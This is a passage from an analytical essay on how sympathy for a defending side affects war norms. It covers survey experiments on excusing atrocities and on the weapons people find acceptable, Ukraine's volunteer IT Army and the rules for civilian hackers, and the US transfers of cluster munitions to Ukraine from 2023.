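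The wording of the questions may also have made people look more forgiving than they were. In the version where defenders commit the massacre, Westria started the war, so someone might reasonably deny that it had any right to punish Eastland's soldiers, yet want Eastland's own courts or an international tribunal to try them. The ethics question was about the soldiers who attacked the base, so some people may have been approving of the assault but not the executions. These problems don't affect the comparison between the two versions without a massacre, which is the firmest result in the study.

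### Walzer, McMahan and Keohane respond

The journal that published the experiment also printed three responses. Two came from the philosophers whose dispute over the moral equality of soldiers had prompted the experiment.

Walzer objected to the word "ethically" in *On Reciprocity and Practical Morality* (2019). He holds that soldiers in an unjust war act within their rights, but people have a right to do many things that others may criticize. He also thought the stories made the justice of the war too certain. In a real war, the aggressor's government would deny the charge, and most of its soldiers would believe the denial. The experiment is therefore a poor model of many wars, but a better one of the wars that produce sympathetic defenders, in which most onlookers agree about who attacked whom.

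Walzer's main complaint was that the stories gave Americans no reason to think about themselves. He recalled a camp for German prisoners near his home town in Pennsylvania in the 1940s. Nobody he knew thought the prisoners were treated too leniently, probably because people were thinking of American prisoners in Germany. He suggested asking Americans how an enemy should treat captured American soldiers before asking them about enemy soldiers. He cited the 1941 poll, in which Londoners were less keen on reprisal raids than people in safer areas, as evidence that this might change the answers.

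Sagan accepted in the interview that this kind of prompt would probably change people's answers. But he pointed out that a prompt about enemy atrocities would probably make their answers harsher, and that such atrocities are common in real wars. He also doubted that the golden rule comes naturally, since parents have to repeat it so often. In their reply, Sagan and Valentino argued that all three critics had underestimated how much of the public wants revenge.

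McMahan drew a different lesson in *Extremism and Confusion in American Views about the Ethics of War* (2019). He observed that respondents' views clustered at the extremes, that apparent sympathy for pacifism went along with very harsh views on punishing soldiers, and that few seemed to have considered what their answers would allow an enemy to do to captured Americans. The data contain other evidence of confusion. More than a fifth of readers would have let the aggressor imprison defenders who had broken no rules, and about half of those readers had concluded that the defenders' war was unjust. In a separate 2018 survey, 68 percent of Americans agreed that ethics "just don't apply" in war.

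Sagan replied that the public is confused about many things and votes on them anyway. That seems right when predicting whether voters will restrain a government that wants to help a popular defender break a rule, because their first reactions matter even when they are badly thought out. But confused opinions may be easy to change, so they are a poor guide to what the public would accept after a long debate.

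McMahan also denied that the results show it would be dangerous to write his view of soldiers into law. Sagan and Valentino had argued that such a law would reinforce the instincts that lead people to excuse massacres, and that the laws of war should restrain those instincts. In practice they disagree less than it seems, because McMahan also wants the law to treat both sides alike for now.

The third respondent, the political scientist Robert Keohane, wanted the experiment repeated before anyone drew broad conclusions from it. In *The Condemnation-Absolution Syndrome* (2019), he suggested that if the findings held up, researchers could then compare countries.

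An Israeli experiment that Sagan and Valentino describe gives some support to their findings. Yitzhak Benbaji, Amir Falk and Yuval Feldman asked Israelis to imagine commanding an army unit with orders to capture a hill. Some learned that their side had started the war to seize gas deposits, and others that their side was defending against such an attack. The defenders were more willing to accept an attack that killed uninvolved civilians. More than half of those on the aggressor's side failed to identify the other side as the just one, which supports McMahan's warning that both sides in a real war would claim any extra permissions meant for the just side.

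### When people hear about the law first

Researchers have also repeated an experiment by Sagan and Valentino, with less bleak results. In 2017 the pair reported that about 60 percent of Americans would support dropping a nuclear bomb on Iran to avoid an invasion that would kill 20,000 American soldiers, whether the bomb would kill 100,000 Iranians or two million.

According to UMass Amherst, Carpenter's university, Charli Carpenter and Alex Montgomery ran a version of that experiment with some new questions. Sagan and Valentino had made people choose between killing civilians and continuing a bloody ground war. When Carpenter and Montgomery let people answer in their own words, most rejected both options and preferred negotiation, withdrawal or air attacks on military targets. More than 80 percent agreed at least somewhat that civilians should never be the object of attack. People were also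 much less likely to approve of the strike if the researchers first asked them to think about law and ethics.

This suggests that a ban's supporters can do harm by staying silent, even if nobody mistakes their silence for consent. If governments and campaigners don't mention the rule when a popular defender breaks it, the public may not think about the rule.

In a related paper, Carpenter and Montgomery asked people whether it was legal to bomb civilians. Those who had already considered the Iran scenario were much more likely to say it was. Considering whether to break a rule in a hard case seems to have changed what people thought the rule was. An excused breach might weaken a norm in a similar way, but the experiment measured answers within a single survey, and a lasting change in belief would be much harder to produce.

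### Which weapons Americans dislike most

The soldiers in Sagan and Valentino's experiment used ordinary weapons, so the results cannot show whether people would excuse a defender for using a banned one. Allison, Herzog and Sukin (2026) studied attitudes to the weapons themselves in *Too brutal for war*. In January 2023 they surveyed 1,046 American adults through Prolific, an online panel, with quotas for age, sex and ethnicity.

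The study was a conjoint experiment, in which researchers build imaginary options by combining features at random and ask people to judge them. In the scenario, Japan was fighting China and Russia over natural resources in the East China Sea, and the United States was considering a strike on a Chinese or Russian factory that made weapons for warships in that sea. Each strike used one of six types of weapon, had a 65 or 95 percent chance of destroying the factory, and would kill "some", "many" or "a massive amount of" people.

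Each participant saw ten pairs of strikes, rated each strike from 1 (strong disapproval) to 5 (strong approval), and then picked one from each pair. Because the computer combined the features at random, cluster munitions were as likely as any other weapon to appear with high or low casualties. The average difference in ratings between cluster and conventional strikes therefore measures how much the type of weapon matters when the stated casualties and chance of success are the same. The table gives these average effects in points on the rating scale.

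| Change in the strike | Effect on approval |
|---|---|
| Cyber instead of conventional weapons | +0.06 |
| Cluster munitions instead of conventional weapons | −0.24 |
| Chemical instead of conventional weapons | −0.73 |
| Biological instead of conventional weapons | −0.76 |
| Nuclear instead of conventional weapons | −0.91 |
| 95 instead of 65 percent chance of success | +0.18 |
| "Many" instead of "some" deaths | −0.33 |
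| "A massive amount of" instead of "some" deaths | −0.57 |

Respondents found cyber attacks the most acceptable, followed by conventional weapons, cluster munitions, chemical weapons, biological weapons and nuclear weapons. The difference in approval between cyber attacks and conventional strikes was so small that it could be due to chance, and chemical and biological weapons were nearly level. The large drop in approval came between cluster munitions and chemical weapons.

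Adding these numbers together gives a score for each strike. A conventional strike with a 65 percent chance of success and "some" deaths scored about 2.84. The same strike with cluster munitions and a 95 percent chance of success scored about 2.78, so the dislike of cluster munitions slightly outweighed a large gain in effectiveness. But people still preferred a cluster strike that killed "some" to a conventional one that killed "many". Their dislike of nuclear weapons was strong enough that, on average, they preferred a conventional strike that would kill "a massive amount of" people to a nuclear strike that would kill "some".

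Allison and colleagues also report Cohen's *d*, the gap between two average ratings divided by how much individual ratings vary. Researchers commonly treat 0.2 as small and 0.5 as medium. Ratings for nuclear, chemical and biological weapons each differed from those for the other types by a medium to large amount, while the gap between cluster and conventional strikes was about 0.2.

Allison and colleagues conclude that people judge weapons partly by category, so that words like "nuclear" or "chemical" carry moral associations. Disapproval of cluster munitions has another possible explanation. The stories stated how many people a strike would kill but did not mention people who might step on unexploded bomblets years later. Someone who rated cluster strikes lower because of those later casualties was counting casualties sensibly, and may not have cared whether a treaty banned the weapon.

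The researchers also checked whether fear of retaliation could explain the ranking. About 87 percent of respondents expected a significant counterattack after a conventional strike, almost the same share expected one after a chemical strike, and respondents thought cluster strikes the most likely to provoke one. This makes fear of retaliation a less likely explanation but doesn't rule it out, because the researchers did not ask how bad a counterattack would be. People may expect a counterattack after both a conventional and a nuclear strike but fear the response to a nuclear strike far more.

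An earlier study by Smetana and colleagues found that Americans disliked chemical weapons more than nuclear ones, possibly because they associate chemical weapons with "rogue" states. Allison and colleagues, who did not remind people of such states, found the opposite. If the association does matter, a weapon's reputation depends partly on who people think uses it, so use by a popular defender could improve that reputation. This is speculation, but an experiment could test it.

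### Between the experiments and Ukraine

Sagan and Valentino varied the cause but kept the weapon the same. Allison and colleagues compared different weapons, but the United States was acting on Japan's side in all their stories. Neither experiment shows whether people would excuse a defender for using a weapon that they would condemn an aggressor for using. Researchers could test this by describing the same cluster attack to two groups, with the attacker as a defender in one version and an aggressor in the other. They could then ask both groups whether they excuse the attack and whether the ban should stay in force, since someone can forgive a defender and still support the ban.

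Polls from July 2023, just after the United States agreed to send Ukraine cluster munitions, are closer to the real situation, though they have no comparison group. YouGov (2023) surveyed 1,500 Americans for *The Economist* and found that 33 percent favoured sending cluster bombs and 42 percent opposed it. About half wanted to maintain or increase military aid to Ukraine, and tanks, fighter jets and long-range missiles were all more popular than cluster bombs.

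Quinnipiac University found stronger opposition that month, with 51 percent disapproving and 39 percent approving. It asked about President Biden's authorization of the shipment "despite concerns from human rights groups that they endanger civilians". That phrase may have raised disapproval, as a reminder about law and ethics did in Carpenter and Montgomery's experiment. Mentioning Biden could also have pushed his supporters and opponents in opposite directions.

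In the same Quinnipiac poll, 64 percent thought supporting Ukraine was in the US national interest. Since only 39 percent approved of the shipment, at least a quarter of Americans must have favored supporting Ukraine without approving of it. Their sympathy for the defender was not enough to make them approve of sending the weapon.

The split between Democrats and Republicans over cluster bombs fits sympathy for Ukraine better than concern about the weapon. YouGov found Democrats more likely than Republicans to favour every form of aid it asked about, including cluster bombs. Allison and colleagues cite 2023 polling in which a plurality of Democrats backed the decision to send them and a majority of Republicans opposed it. But a Democratic president made the decision, so party loyalty could have produced the same split.

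One poll measured opinion in Britain, which had joined the ban on cluster bombs. On 10 July, 5,979 British adults answered YouGov's *Do you think the UK government should encourage or discourage the US* (2023), a question about supplying the weapons to Ukraine. No answer drew more than 40 percent, so most Britons did not want their government to encourage the shipment. Unlike the Americans and Britons in these polls, Ukrainians risked having to live among unexploded bomblets, or under Russian occupation if Ukraine lost. They might weigh those risks very differently.

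Public disapproval did not stop the shipment. Allison and colleagues think opposition in the United States had little effect because Americans regard cluster munitions more like conventional weapons than like weapons of mass destruction. In their survey, more than two-thirds of respondents strongly supported banning nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, but less than a third strongly supported banning cluster munitions. A president can more easily ignore a majority's disapproval if few of its members feel strongly.

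## Ukraine's volunteer hackers and the rules for cyber operations, 2022 to 2026

On 26 February 2022, two days after Russia's full-scale invasion, Ukraine's deputy prime minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, invited people with computer skills to join an "IT Army" and attack Russia online. The group's Telegram channel soon gained 120,000 members in one day. Many volunteers lived in countries that were not at war, and their governments had spent years promoting rules against this kind of hacking.

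Those rules were already much weaker than the bans on landmines or poison gas before sympathy for Ukraine could have weakened them further. Cyber attacks also shock people less. In a survey by Allison and colleagues, Americans disapproved of them no more than of conventional strikes.

### The rules before the invasion

In 2015 a group of government experts at the United Nations, including Americans, Britons, Chinese and Russians, agreed on eleven norms for how states should behave in cyberspace. Two of them are that states should not intentionally damage another state's critical infrastructure or disrupt the public services it provides, and should not knowingly let anyone use their territory for "internationally wrongful acts" carried out by computer. Every UN member endorsed the norms in March 2021. They are political promises, so no state can take another to court for breaking them.

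The norms had been universal for less than a year when Russia invaded, and states had already broken them. In December 2015, five months after the experts finished their report, hackers cut electricity to part of western Ukraine. American prosecutors later charged Russian military intelligence officers with the attack. The 2022 invasion began with an attack on the Viasat satellite network, which caused more than two weeks of internet outages, according to EU Cyber Direct, a European research project. The next day, an attack with data-wiping software slowed the processing of refugees entering Romania.

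Civilians had also been hacking their countries' enemies since at least the 1990s. Hackers who apparently included Russian civilians attacked Estonian websites in 2007 and Georgian ones in 2008. *Cyber vigilantism in support of Ukraine* (Väljataga, 2022) notes that Russian police and intelligence agencies were reluctant to investigate either set of attacks.

The law of war is much older than the UN norms and is legally binding. It does not forbid hacking, including by civilians against military targets. *Civilian hackers in war* (Rodenhäuser, 2026) explains that civilians lose their protection from attack only while they take a direct part in hostilities. On the Red Cross's interpretation, a hacker takes a direct part if the operation meets three conditions. It must be likely to harm the enemy's military operations or to cause death, injury or destruction, it must cause that harm directly,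 and the hacker must intend it to help one side against the other.

Under these rules, a volunteer hacker who disrupts an army's communications is attacking a lawful target but may become one too. Crashing a bank's website is much harder to justify, yet a volunteer who does it will probably stay protected from military attack. Either hacker could go to prison if caught, because only members of the armed forces have immunity from prosecution for lawful acts of war.

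### How the IT Army worked

Fedorov promised "tasks for everyone", and organizers posted targets on the Telegram channel. The list started with 31 government and commercial websites and later grew to more than 600, the journalist Kim Zetter said in a talk covered in The Register's *Russian invasion has dangerously destabilized cyber security norms*. Volunteers mostly carried out denial-of-service attacks, in which many computers flood a website with traffic until it stops responding. Two days after the call, they took down the Moscow Stock Exchange's website, and Fedorov celebrated that it had gone down in five minutes.

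Taking part required little skill. *Ukraine digital army brews cyberattacks, intel and infowar* (Bajak, 2022) reported that volunteers wrote software that let anyone with a phone or computer join an attack. DW's *Inside Ukraine's cyber guerrilla army* (2022) describes Jens, an IT professional in Denmark who took part for about an hour each morning before work. He checked Telegram for the day's list of Russian organizations and started a program.

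The channel had about 300,000 subscribers at its peak, but nobody knows how many of them attacked anything. Russian officials said in May 2022 that more than 65,000 "sofa hackers" from the United States, Turkey, Georgia and the European Union had taken part, a number they had reason to exaggerate. Yegor Aushev, a Ukrainian cybersecurity entrepreneur, said a smaller group of nearly a thousand experienced specialists worked closely with the government.

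Victor Zhora, the deputy head of Ukraine's cybersecurity agency, had said that the volunteers would attack only military targets. But *'Patriotic Hacking' Is No Exception* (Healey and Grinberg, 2022) points out that the volunteers also hit the fertilizer producer Uralkali and Russia's alcohol distribution. In July 2022 the volunteers' channel announced a campaign against online banking, which grew from a handful of target banks to well over fifty. Another attack shut down the system that tracks consumer goods across Russia.

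The volunteers showed some restraint. Zetter said they seemed to avoid disrupting emergency services, and the group later said it had long refused to attack healthcare. Most of the damage was temporary. In The Record's *How Ukraine's volunteer hackers have created a 'coordinated machine' around low-level attacks* (2024), an organizer who goes by Ted said the attacks would not win the war but could wear people down, disrupt business and force companies to spend money on defence.

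Ukraine's government has repeatedly denied controlling the IT Army. Zhora told one of the *Lawfare* writers in 2022 that he was "confident that there is no coordination". Yet Fedorov had founded the group, and his ministry was still publishing its results in September 2022, including the disruption of more than 2,400 online services in two weeks. Euromaidan Press reported that people associated with the ministry helped run the group's channel. Stefan Soesanto, a Swiss-based researcher, suspected that a more skilled in-house team was either made up of Ukrainian defence and intelligence staff or had direct ties to them. CEPA, a think tank in Washington, later published a report that 25 to 30 "generals" from government agencies were organizing operations.

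Healey and Grinberg rate state involvement on a scale from one, where a government helps to stop an attack, to ten, where it attacks using its own forces and outsiders together. They think Ukraine started at six or higher, where a government coordinates attacks, and may have dropped to four, where it only encourages them. According to Rodenhäuser, a government is not legally responsible for hackers just because it praises them or gives them tools to use as they like, but it probably is if officials instruct them to attack specific targets. The early target list is therefore the strongest evidence that Ukraine was responsible, and the case that it was responsible for the later attacks is weaker.

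### The exchange in *Lawfare*

Healey and Grinberg published their article in September 2022 on *Lawfare*, an American website about national security law. They wanted Western governments to keep supporting Ukraine and condemning Russian atrocities. But they argued that these governments could not enforce the norms selectively, because they had asked the whole world to accept them. They recommended that governments publicly discourage their own citizens from joining Ukraine's volunteer hackers, and press Ukraine to put the hackers under a proper chain of command and choose their targets more carefully. They also suggested considering the issue when Ukraine applied to join the EU and NATO.

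Two military lawyers, Pascucci and Sanger (2022), replied that November in *Cyber Norms in the Context of Armed Conflict*. They quoted the 2021 UN report, under which the norms do not limit action "otherwise consistent with international law", and argued that Ukraine therefore kept its full right of self-defence when it endorsed the norms. They added that the norms exist largely to prevent conflict, and Russia had already started one. In their view, Ukraine had established at most a narrow exception, that a country under armed attack need not observe cyber norms towards its attacker.

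Pascucci and Sanger have the better argument about whether the infrastructure norm bound Ukraine. The UN text supports them, and Healey and Grinberg had already conceded that the norms might not cover the two countries at war. But the UN text protects only conduct that is otherwise lawful, and Pascucci and Sanger never check the IT Army's targets against the law of war. That law applies equally to both sides, so the fact that Ukraine was invaded does not settle whether those targets were lawful.

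Lawyers disagree about whether crashing a bank's website is legally an "attack". Some governments count only operations that cause physical damage or something comparable, while others, along with the Red Cross, also count operations that disable a system. Rodenhäuser argues that even an operation short of an attack can be unlawful, because Additional Protocol I requires armies to take constant care to spare civilians and to direct their operations only against military objectives. On that reading, disrupting the supply of fertilizer or alcohol is hard to defend.

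Pascucci and Sanger's argument is also too broad. They write that a state can stop observing a norm "of its own volition and under any conditions", which would let Russia do the same. Even their narrower exception lets each state decide for itself whether it qualifies, and Russia too claimed self-defence when it invaded Ukraine.

Healey and Grinberg have a stronger case about countries that were not at war. Denmark, Jens's country, was not fighting off an invasion. Pascucci and Sanger accept that a government must take appropriate action once it knows that hackers are using its territory to violate other states' rights, and that American prosecutors could charge an American volunteer. A host government could answer that the norm covers only wrongful acts, and that helping a lawful defence is not wrongful. That argument might excuse hacking the Russian army, but it would be a weak defence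 for attacking a bank.

Pascucci and Sanger end their reply with a broader objection, asking why a norm should restrict cyber operations that can achieve peacefully what would otherwise take violence. This is a good reason not to regulate hacking more strictly than bombing. But it only weakly supports the IT Army, whose attacks, such as crashing bank websites, came in addition to the fighting and don't seem to have replaced any missile strikes.

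### What the volunteers' own governments did

In March 2022 a Western official told *The Guardian* that they would "strongly discourage" people from getting involved, according to Computing's *'Unintended consequences'*. But Väljataga found in the same month that governments had said much more about citizens who travelled to Ukraine to fight. Latvia and the Czech Republic had changed their laws to allow it, and Japan said it remained a crime. None of these statements dealt with people who joined the war from a computer at home.

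Companies in Estonia also took part. A Ukrainian-owned firm released an app for attacking Russian websites. Another firm offered rewards for finding weaknesses in Russian critical infrastructure and planned to pass the findings to Ukrainian hackers. Zetter said neither seemed to have drawn criticism from other NATO or EU members. She asked whether Berlin, Brussels and Washington would accept it if a Russian-owned company in Germany did the same to Ukraine.

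Governments had been stricter in earlier cases. Before the invasion of Iraq in 2003, an American agency warned citizens that "patriotic hacking" was a felony and that the government did not condone it, even though the hackers would have been on America's side. Russia faced heavy criticism for refusing to help investigate the attacks on Estonia in 2007, although Healey and Grinberg think the Kremlin probably did no more than encourage them. They think Western governments in 2022 knew about the attacks from their own territory but were unwilling to act officially.

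Sympathy for Ukraine probably explains part of this difference, but other factors matter too. Estonia was at peace in 2007, whereas in 2022 Russia had invaded Ukraine and was carrying out destructive cyber attacks itself. The volunteers did little lasting harm, and governments that were sending Ukraine rockets and tanks had little reason to worry that volunteer hackers would provoke Russia. The 2003 warning shows that a government can discourage hacking even on behalf of a cause it supports. Most governments never explained why they tolerated the attacks.

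### The Red Cross rules of October 2023

In October 2023 the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) published eight rules that Rodenhäuser co-wrote for civilian hackers in wartime. Hackers must not attack civilian targets or use malware that spreads indiscriminately, and must minimize harm to civilians when they attack military targets. They must leave hospitals and aid organizations alone, and must not attack drinking water systems, dams or nuclear power stations. They must not use threats to terrorize civilians or encourage others to break the law. They must follow these rules even if the enemy does not.

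These rules restate existing law in plain language, including the principle that it applies equally to all sides. The ICRC also reminded governments that they must not encourage civilians to break the law of war and must try to prevent hackers on their territory from breaking it.

Several Ukrainian groups rejected the rules at once. The Record's *'War has no rules'* reported that Hdr0 defaced the website of the Russian Red Cross and declared that "there are no rules in war". Sean Townsend, the spokesman of the Ukrainian Cyber Alliance, argued that hacking was one of the most humane ways to attack an enemy's infrastructure, even hospitals and power plants, compared with bombing. He added that the Red Cross should worry more about Russia's crimes, which he said included genocide and torture.

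The two largest groups then promised to comply, according to the BBC's *Ukraine cyber-conflict*. Killnet, a pro-Russian group, had first said it would ignore the rules but changed its mind within days. A spokesman for the IT Army said it would "make best efforts to follow the rules", even if this put it at a disadvantage.

Killnet was attacking Israeli targets soon after Hamas's assault on Israel that month. QuoIntelligence's *Analysis of The Red Cross' Rules Of Engagement For Hacktivists* (2023) judged that the group would very probably keep attacking civilian targets and that its leader's promise could be another attempt to show off.

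It is harder to tell whether the IT Army kept its promise. That autumn, Ukrainian volunteers knocked the largest telephone and internet providers in Russian-occupied Ukraine offline. Civilians under occupation relied on those networks, and Russian troops may have too. Fedorov also publicized an attack on a Russian airline booking system, asking why Russian airports should operate when Ukrainian ones could not. In late 2025 the IT Army's website still gave its mission as "crippling aggressor economies" and blocking vital financial, infrastructural and government services. A group that followed the first Red Cross rule would have to give up much of that mission. But public records of the IT Army's attacks have become scarcer since 2022, according to CSIS's *The IT Army of Ukraine*, so its recent targets are less clear than its stated aims.

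QuoIntelligence found that no government had publicly responded to the ICRC's reminder by November 2023. A year later, governments at an international Red Cross conference adopted a resolution expressing concern that civilians might not know the risks and legal limits of wartime hacking. In 2025 every UN member endorsed the 2015 norms again. Governments therefore still formally support the rules, even though civilian hacking has continued.

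### Cyber reserves, other wars and licences to hack

Ukraine has been trying to move its hackers into the armed forces. A bill submitted to parliament in December 2024 would create a separate Cyber Forces branch with a reserve of civilian specialists. Reservists could work from anywhere in the world if they had the technology and an order from their commanders, according to 24 Kanal's *Высокие зарплаты и серьезные задачи* (2026). Bonuses for the most important operations would reach about 1.33 million hryvnias. Parliament had not passed the bill by November 2026, when the soldier Viktor Taran complained in *Кібервійська України воюють без закону* (2026) that people already fighting online lacked a proper legal basis.

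The law would fix some of the problems Healey and Grinberg criticized. Members of the armed forces have commanders who are responsible for them, and Rodenhäuser considers joining the armed forces the clearest way for hackers to gain immunity from prosecution for lawful acts of war. But reservists could create a new problem for countries that host them. If a reservist attacked Russia from Germany, the attack would be harder to overlook than one by a civilian hacker, because Germany would be hosting a member of Ukraine's armed forces.

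Soesanto (2022) explains in *The IT Army of Ukraine* that Ukrainian officials had discussed a volunteer cyber force for years before 2022, partly because they admired the cyber unit of Estonia's volunteer Defence League. The Estonian unit is purely defensive, but Ukraine has become an example for others because of the IT Army's attacks. CEPA's article describes the IT Army as a possible model for Taiwan and for countries that cannot afford a military cyber command. The article clearly cites Ukraine as an example, but it was written by a journalist, not by a government that has adopted the model.

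Civilian hackers have also joined the conflicts between Israel and Hamas, Israel and Iran, and India and Pakistan. Ukraine's example is not clearly the cause, because hackers were taking sides in wars long before 2022. The Syrian Electronic Army appeared in 2011, and Greek hackers took down more than 150 Azerbaijani government websites in 2020 to support Armenia. Rodenhäuser does not trace the later groups to Ukraine, and emphasizes how easily thousands of people can now organize online. Ukraine may have made the practice more popular or respectable, but the growth in numbers alone is not enough to establish that.

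Proposals to license private hacking predate Ukraine's IT Army. Members of the US Congress introduced bills in 2017 and 2019 to let companies hack back against intruders. A 2025 bill would revive letters of marque, the licences governments once gave to privateers, for use against foreign cybercriminals. Its sponsor, David Schweikert, justified it by citing Americans' losses from online scams, not the war in Ukraine.

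A Russian proposal is a closer parallel to the IT Army. In February 2023 Alexander Khinshtein, a senior member of Russia's parliament, suggested protecting hackers from prosecution if they acted in Russia's interests. He did so after a year of attacks by Ukraine's volunteers, but Russia had been reluctant to investigate hackers who served its interests since at least 2007, so it had little need of Ukraine's example. Rodenhäuser warns that any law allowing civilians to hack for their country during a war would be problematic unless it also required them to obey the law of war.

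## Cluster munitions for Ukraine, 2023 to 2026

The ban on cluster munitions was much firmer than the UN's voluntary cyber norms. As of July 2023, no member country was known to have used the weapons since the treaty was adopted in 2008. But Russia, Ukraine and the United States had not joined it.

### Before the American shipments

On the first day of the invasion, a Russian missile scattered bomblets over the grounds of a hospital in Vuhledar, in eastern Ukraine. By June 2025 the Ukrainian authorities had recorded 5,974 Russian cluster attacks, according to *Cluster Munition Monitor 2025* (2025), an annual survey by the Cluster Munition Coalition, which campaigns for the ban. That count comes from one side in the war, and the coalition says nobody can document the attacks systematically while the fighting continues.

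Ukraine also used the weapon early. On 6 or 7 March 2022, less than two weeks after the invasion began, its forces reportedly fired cluster rockets at Husarivka, a Russian-held village in the Kharkiv region. Ukraine does not deny using cluster munitions and says that its forces strictly follow the laws of war. The United States therefore gave Ukraine a much larger supply of a weapon its army was already using, along with the public backing of a powerful ally.

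Before 2023, the United States had probably exported more cluster munitions than any other country, sending hundreds of thousands of them to at least 30 countries and other areas. But it almost stopped using them after invading Iraq in 2003, though it used them in a strike in Yemen in 2009. It last budgeted money for new ones in 2007, and its last manufacturer stopped making them in 2016. Congress also barred exports of any cluster munition if more than 1 percent of its bomblets failed to explode.

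American officials had also criticized Russia for using cluster munitions. In March 2022 Linda Thomas-Greenfield, the US ambassador to the United Nations, told the General Assembly that the weapons had no place on the battlefield. Her office later amended the transcript to narrow the criticism. The United States began supplying cluster munitions to Ukraine in July 2023.

### Why Washington sent them

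In the summer of 2023 Ukraine was attacking heavily fortified Russian lines and running short of artillery shells. Its gunners fired several thousand a day, while American factories made about 24,000 a month. The United States had large stocks of old cluster shells that fitted the same guns. Ukrinform's *Pentagon announces new assistance package to Ukraine containing cluster munitions* reported that on 7 July Colin Kahl, a senior Pentagon official, announced an $800 million package that included them. President Biden called the decision very difficult and said that the Ukrainians were running out of ammunition.

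The military case for sending cluster shells was good. A cluster shell spreads its bomblets over a wide area, so a gunner can hit scattered soldiers or vehicles with fewer rounds. The old shells would also keep Ukraine's guns firing until factories could make more ordinary ones. American officials argued that civilians would suffer more from a Russian advance than from unexploded bomblets, and Russia had already left so many bomblets and mines that much of the land would need clearing anyway.

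Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, also argued on moral grounds that Ukraine would be firing the shells to defend its own country, not in a foreign one. A government that answers to the people who will live among the bomblets has a better claim to take that risk than the United States had when it bombed Laos. But many of the people closest to the front were living under Russian occupation and had no say, and some of the victims will be children.

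Ukraine's defence minister, Oleksii Reznikov, made five promises about the shells. Ukraine would fire them only within its internationally recognized territory, keep them out of cities, record where it used them, clear those areas first after the war, and report to its partners. A video posted by Ukraine's special forces in August 2024 casts some doubt on the first promise, because it appears to show a cluster attack in Russia's Kursk region. Russian officials have made dozens of similar allegations, but the Cluster Munition Coalition could not verify them.

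The shells did not meet Congress's 1 percent limit, so Biden used an exception in the Foreign Assistance Act that lets a president override such limits when he or she judges that vital national security interests require it.

The shell shortage led the United States to consider sending cluster munitions, and sympathy for Ukraine probably made it easier to approve them. In 2016 the Obama administration suspended deliveries of cluster bombs to Saudi Arabia after reports that they were harming civilians in Yemen, even though that model officially met the 1 percent limit. Saudi Arabia was also an American partner, but far fewer people wanted it to win its war. The comparison is imperfect, because the Saudis had plenty of other weapons while Ukraine was running out of shells.

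### How many bomblets fail

Pentagon officials said that fewer than 2.35 percent of the bomblets in the shells for Ukraine would fail to explode, and that the test data behind this figure were classified. Older data for the same bomblets show failure rates of 6 to 14 percent. The rate is often higher in combat, where wind, soft soil and dense vegetation can stop a bomblet from going off. People who clear battlefields commonly expect rates of 10 percent or more.

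The two main types of shell that the United States sent carry 72 and 88 bomblets. A 72-bomblet shell would leave fewer than two duds on average at the Pentagon's failure rate, and about ten at 14 percent. Kahl said Russian cluster munitions failed much more often, at rates of 30 to 40 percent. That is a fair comparison of individual shells, but the danger to farmers also depends on how many shells each army fires. The United States has never said how many it sent, so outsiders cannot estimate how many American duds are in Ukrainian soil.

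Even the official figure was more than twice what American law normally allowed. Officials presented Ukraine as a special case and chose the most favourable estimate of the harm. They did not argue that the legal limit was wrong or that Congress should repeal it.

The United States kept sending cluster munitions after the first shipment, and by October 2024 it had announced at least seven transfers in total. The transfers had expanded beyond artillery shells, and some included ballistic missiles that each scatter 300 or 950 bomblets. In the last two announcements, the Pentagon did not specify which cluster munitions it was sending. The Cluster Munition Coalition found no evidence of further American transfers up to August 2025.

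### What the allies said

The treaty's members had promised to discourage others from using cluster munitions, but in July 2023 those closest to Washington did so very gently.

Britain's prime minister, Rishi Sunak, noted that his country had signed a convention that discouraged the use of the weapons, then talked about the tanks and other arms it was sending. Canada said that it complied fully with the treaty and took seriously its duty to encourage others to join. Spain's defence minister, Margarita Robles, said more bluntly that she supported the legitimate defence of Ukraine but opposed cluster bombs. New Zealand's prime minister, Chris Hipkins, called the weapons indiscriminate and said that the White House knew of his country's opposition.

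Germany went furthest in excusing the American decision. A government spokesman said he was certain that Germany's American friends had not taken it lightly. President Frank-Walter Steinmeier, who had signed the treaty as foreign minister in 2008, said that Germany's position was still right but that it could not stand in the way of the United States in the current situation.

Cambodia was not a party to the treaty, but its prime minister at the time, Hun Sen, asked Biden and Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, not to use the weapons, because American bomblets from half a century earlier were still killing and maiming Cambodians.

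The Cluster Munition Coalition counted 22 countries whose leaders expressed concern about the transfers, and only Cambodia was outside the treaty. At least 41 countries have condemned the use of cluster munitions in Ukraine, usually with Russia in mind. They include Ukraine, Estonia, Finland, Georgia, Greece, Latvia, Lithuania, Poland and Romania, but in December 2024 all nine of these abstained on a UN resolution supporting the ban.

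Sympathy for Ukraine might explain this difference, and so might Russia's earlier use of cluster munitions, but the weapon's usefulness cannot. Russia has also repeatedly fired them into crowded cities, while the American shells were meant for trenches and gun positions. A government could reasonably object more to Russia's use without favouring either side, but that would not explain why members of a treaty that bans both uses said so little about Ukraine's.

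Germany's position became more awkward in July 2024, when the broadcaster NDR reported that the US Army had been sending Ukraine cluster shells from its depot at Miesau, in western Germany, through Germany and Poland. The treaty defines a transfer as involving a change of ownership and control as well as movement, so Germany could argue that it transferred nothing, because the shells belonged to the United States. The treaty's members have never agreed on whether a member assists a transfer by letting the shells cross its territory. More than three dozen of them have said nothing about transit, foreign stockpiles or the other disputed parts of the text.

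### The votes in Congress

Opponents in Congress tried several times to stop the shipments. In July 2023 the House of Representatives rejected a ban on sending cluster munitions to Ukraine by 276 votes to 147, and that September it rejected another by 269 to 160. About two-thirds of those who supported the July ban were Republicans, many of whom opposed military aid to Ukraine in general, so a vote for the ban did not necessarily reflect opposition to the weapon itself.

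In July 2025, Sara Jacobs, a Democrat, and Morgan Luttrell, a Republican, asked the House Armed Services Committee to bar spending on any export of cluster munitions. This was a cleaner test because the proposal did not single out Ukraine. The committee rejected the amendment 42 to 15, with members of both parties voting against it. More Americans had opposed the first shipment than favoured it, but none of these proposals came close to a majority.

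### Whether there was a norm to break

A treaty binds only the states that join it, so people who defend the shipments often argue that the United States broke no norm. The political scientist Elvira Rosert, who has studied why governments restricted napalm decades before they banned cluster munitions, disagrees. She argues that a state can violate the norm without having joined the treaty.

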